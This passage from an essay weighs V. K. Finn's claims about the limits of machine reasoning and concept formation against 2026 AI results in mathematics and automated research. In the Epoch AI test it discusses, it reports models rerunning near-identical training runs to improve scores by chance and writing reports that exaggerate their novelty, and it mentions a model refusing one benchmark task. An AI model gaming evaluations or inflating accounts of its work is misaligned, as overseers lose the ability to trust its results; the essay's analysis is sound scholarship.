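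"Supporting reason" is a modest requirement. The machine meets it by showing the researcher that case 8 has no explanation, or by giving a doctor a list of causes to rate. A well-designed spreadsheet might meet it too. A partner system differs from other research tools because of the other half of Finn's description, which requires the machine itself to do the work of understanding.

The division of work between the machine and the researcher can also shift. Mikheyenkova placed the choice of strategy in the interactive mode, but in the diabetes study the machine ran all 16 strategies, and a simple program could have ranked them by their results. People still had to decide which strategies to include and how to weigh an opposite prediction against a contradictory one. Anyone applying Finn's definition should therefore record who did what in a particular investigation, because the label "interactive"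 covers very different amounts of human work.

Mikheyenkova also argued for keeping a person in the system because humans are responsible for final decisions. She concluded that people must be able to interpret and explain the machine's results, or they have no proper basis for accepting them. She noted that interest in explainable AI had grown because successful AI methods were producing results that nobody interpreted.

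Her argument holds even if the machine reasons as well as a person does. A doctor who answers for a patient's treatment needs grounds for it even if the system is usually right, and a doctor can examine and reject a short list of symptoms and hormone levels. But experts can still misjudge a hypothesis they can read. They may give high ratings to causes they already believe in and low ratings to unfamiliar ones, which is a particular risk for a method meant to discover new knowledge. In the diabetes study, the low rating did have some independent support, because the hypothesis disappeared once the researchers had cleaned the data.

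## What Finn thought machines could not do

Finn left reason to the human partner because he thought machines could not carry out some parts of inquiry. In the 2021 interview with Morozov, he named several limits, but he gave better reasons for some than for others.

### The limits and his reasons

In his reply about Newton, Finn said that human reasoning does not reduce to deduction. This is a limit on theorem provers rather than on machines in general, since the JSM method already automates some non-deductive inference. Finn also said that a universal mathematics of reasoning does not exist "yet", which leaves open the possibility of progress.

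He was less cautious about the higher mental functions, which he listed as intention, intuition, initiative, imagination and reflection. He told Morozov that nobody can formalise them, but offered no argument. His view makes most sense if a machine can get its abilities only from rules that someone has written down, as a JSM system does. For a neural network, engineers instead write a training procedure, which adjusts the network's internal settings until it performs well. The network can then recognise faces although nobody has written rules for doing so. So even if nobody can formalise intuition, a machine might still acquire something like it.

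Finn thought that a human was needed to turn an unclear idea into a concept, and this is the limit that matters most for his definition. His stated reason was that this step is the creative side of human activity, but that does not explain why a machine cannot take it. His work on concepts suggests a better reason, which is that a program needs exact descriptions and an unclear idea has none until someone supplies them. This is a serious obstacle for a JSM system, but less of one for a language model, which accepts vague everyday language as input.

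Finn's remaining limit is that no one has explained how nervous tissue gives rise to knowledge. This limit applies to science as much as to machines, and it was why he studied thinking rather than the brain. He heard Konstantin Anokhin lecture on the brain many times and debated with him, but did not change his mind.

The philosopher David Dubrovsky took a different view. In *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* ("The task of creating an artificial general intelligence and the problem of consciousness", 2021), he praised Finn for treating natural intelligence as the main source for the next stage of AI. He thought Finn's approach might help to create general AI, a system with capabilities close to those of human intelligence. But he also claimed to have answered the main theoretical questions about consciousness and the brain.

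Dubrovsky's answer starts from the principle that the same information can exist in different physical forms. He treated mental causes as a kind of informational cause, distinct from physical ones. In his view, a general AI must be able to tell the two apart, so its builders need a theory of consciousness. He conceded that philosophers have no generally accepted one.

Developers built the AI systems of 2026 without a theory of consciousness or a full model of the brain, which supports Finn against Dubrovsky on this point. But they also had no theory of theoretical intelligence, and Finn had doubted that anyone could model the birth of new ideas without one.

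Tarasov was closer to Finn. In a sympathetic review, he based his discussion of the foundations of AI on Finn's exact epistemology and a modified version of the hexagon in which the psychologist Howard Gardner connected AI with philosophy, psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience. His support is a reason to take Finn's programme seriously, but it is not independent evidence that machines have the limits Finn described.

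### Verdicts on particular systems

Finn applied several different criteria when Morozov asked him about existing systems.

| System | What Finn granted | What he found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Recognition, learning and practical value | Identifying causes and forming concepts |
| Programs that play Go | Solving the game | A law by which the solutions arise |
| Machine-made art and music | Imitation | Any progress in understanding creativity |
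| A robot that recharges itself | Recognising a condition and responding to it | Reasoning |

Finn's view of neural networks changed slightly. In 2020 he wrote that machine learning automates only recognition and classification. In the interview he was more generous and credited neural networks with learning, which, unlike classification, is on his list of the abilities of understanding.

He also said that neural networks do not help identify the cause of a phenomenon. His own method does not fully meet this demanding criterion, since it included normal blood sugar among the "causes" in the diabetes study.

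Finn did not name a program when he discussed Go, but an editorial note in the interview mentions AlphaGo, which beat a professional player 5–0 in October 2015. A human champion would fail Finn's test too, because strong players cannot state a law that generates their moves. The test suits a science of Go better than a Go player, so failing it does not show that AlphaGo lacked an ability that human players have.

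Finn's dismissal of machine-made art as imitation is harder to reconcile with his own definition, because an intelligent system is also supposed to imitate human abilities. He probably meant that art programs copy features of finished works, whereas an intelligent system should reproduce the ability behind them, though nobody can tell which a machine has done by looking at a picture.

Finn's separation of art from inquiry is also open to question. Dubrovsky thought that an aesthetic sense always plays some part in cognition, and that developers of general AI should take it into account.

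The robot most clearly fails Finn's definition, since he required reasoning and the robot does not reason. Dubrovsky's paper helps explain why the robot does not reflect either, even though it monitors its own battery. In a person, awareness of the world and awareness of oneself constantly correct each other. Dubrovsky argued that these functions are in effect separate in existing robots.

### Missing abilities, missing explanations and impossibility

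Finn's claims about machines require different kinds of evidence. A test of the robot could refute his claim that it cannot reason. His claim that machine art brings nobody closer to understanding creativity is about what people learn from the machine, so a theory of how the program produces its pictures might refute it, but better pictures would not. His claim that nobody can model the birth of a concept without a human would be refuted by one clear success. Repeated failures would not prove it, because it covers every possible machine that works alone.

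In the interview, Morozov gave an example of machine-made music that passed for human work. This was evidence about ability, but Finn shifted to explanation, answering that the example explained nothing about creativity. He could be right about that even if the programs can compose. He also said that automating artistic intelligence was "hardly" possible, which is weaker than saying no machine could ever do it.

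The interview appeared in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT made large language models widely known. Finn did not discuss such models in it, but they are neural networks, so his verdict on neural networks applies to them and can be tested against the results of 2026.

### New constructions in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that its AI had produced. A unique game consists of variables and constraints on pairs of them, where each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, when the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment of values satisfies almost all the constraints from games in which every assignment satisfies almost none. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

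Proofs in this area often use a code, which is a redundant way of writing a value so that a test can check it by reading only a few positions. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test", different from the long code and the short code already known to specialists. The proof also has a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

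This is strong evidence against the view that neural networks can only recognise and learn. The new code also meets much of Finn's standard for a clear concept, since it has an exact definition and the noise test can be used to check examples.

Deduction is enough to check the proof, but finding it also meant choosing which code to define, and the statement of the conjecture does not specify that. Finn could reply that a proof is only deduction, but he himself argued that research also needs hypotheses and analogies. The same applies to the search for a proof.

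A better reply is that the model started from a clear idea. Khot had stated the conjecture exactly, and specialists knew roughly what a suitable code would have to do. Turing, by contrast, had no exact statement that his definition of an algorithm had to satisfy. The proof shows that a machine can create a new concept to reach an exact goal, but not that it can decide what a vague idea should mean.

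Finn's complaint about missing explanations also still applies. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's 372 new results. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She asked the model Astra what the noise test was supposed to guarantee, and it combined claims from all over the paper into an answer. The definition was exact enough for Lean but still obscure to an expert. Finn had in mind almost the reverse situation, in which a person has a meaningful idea and needs to make it exact.

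Quanta Magazine (2026) reported an earlier result, from May, in which an OpenAI model used ideas from a distant field to find a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Carrying an idea from one field to another looks like the combination of cognitive procedures that Finn assigned to understanding, so he could also accept this result without giving up his limit on reason.

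Posing new questions comes closer to that limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), algorithms have in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. That weakens any claim that people must supply every question. But some conjectures are much more valuable than others. After the announcement of Astra's mathematical results, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the model was not posing interesting new conjectures or building new branches of mathematics. The October results that Aaronson singled out fit this description, since they mostly answered questions people had already asked.

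### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

In experimental research, the goal can be exact while the method is left open. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. They gave each model eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model described experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, so the models' programming skill had little effect on the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip.

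Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning it typically reached a comparable score with less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model refused one of the eight tasks.

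The result counts against Finn's verdict on neural networks, because a system that chooses a useful next experiment has to use earlier results to decide what it still needs to know. That involves several of the abilities Finn assigns to understanding, including the modest form of curiosity. It is much weaker evidence about reason, because Jaffe and Sherburn fixed each problem and its measure of success in advance and chose tasks for their quick feedback. They also acknowledged that research judgement includes picking interesting problems, which TasteVal does not measure.

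*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to invention, run by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a new method for training language models. The testers compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that method.

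Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after the testers adjusted for its slower training, and it seemed to have adapted existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and both wrote reports that exaggerated the novelty of their work.

Finn could cite this as a failure to form a new idea, but the follow-up tests suggest that models may also have trouble carrying one out. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, and they still could not fully match its results. A poor score alone therefore does not show that a model could not have formed the idea. The test also used only one invention.

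Other evaluations found similar weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of research but fell far short on concrete approaches. This result supports Finn only weakly, because the scoring rewards resemblance to human work and would give no credit for a valuable concept nobody had thought of.

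In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) discussed an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra concluded that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A doubling would show that AI greatly strengthens human research, which is what Finn wanted from a partner system, but it would not settle whether people or the AI form the concepts.

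### Research without a human partner

Finn's claim about concepts depends on the interactive mode, so systems that work alone are its most direct test. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) described a system that reads the literature, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers without human help during the run. They gave it nine suggested topics in AI research and encouraged it to explore beyond them. It produced 166 papers on 67 topics. Volunteer reviewers assessed 140 of the papers and found some strong work, along with narrow experiments, weak methods and research integrity problems.

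FARS chose its own questions and wrote its own criteria of success, which is a limited form of the goal-setting that Finn's group left to people. Finn could point out that humans still chose the field, suggested the first topics and limited the system to experiments it could run automatically. He could also say that forming hypotheses is different from forming concepts, since a JSM system also forms hypotheses automatically. To refute him, one of the FARS papers would have to introduce a concept that made an unclear idea exact, and the number of papers is not evidence that any of them did.

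Kovalev's 2024 dissertation at Moscow State University, *Роль символьных методов в задачах общего искусственного интеллекта* ("The role of symbolic methods in the tasks of general AI"), treats the problem of concepts more specifically. Kovalev argued that the main difficulty is creating new knowledge when information is scarce, because a system has to decide from few examples when a new concept is worth forming and how to form it. He thought that AI systems remain tools and that a person may have to supply their initial knowledge, which is close to Finn's position. But he included the JSM method among the approaches that depend on good training examples, so he did not regard this dependence as a weakness of neural networks alone. An appendix gives rules for generating new concepts, which suggests that he thought people could formalise at least part of the process.

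Kovalev's condition would test Finn's view more fairly than an exact conjecture or a score to improve. Testers could take an unclear idea from a young field with few recorded facts and ask a system to define it without human help. They would then check whether the definition picks out new cases that specialists recognise as examples of what they had in mind.
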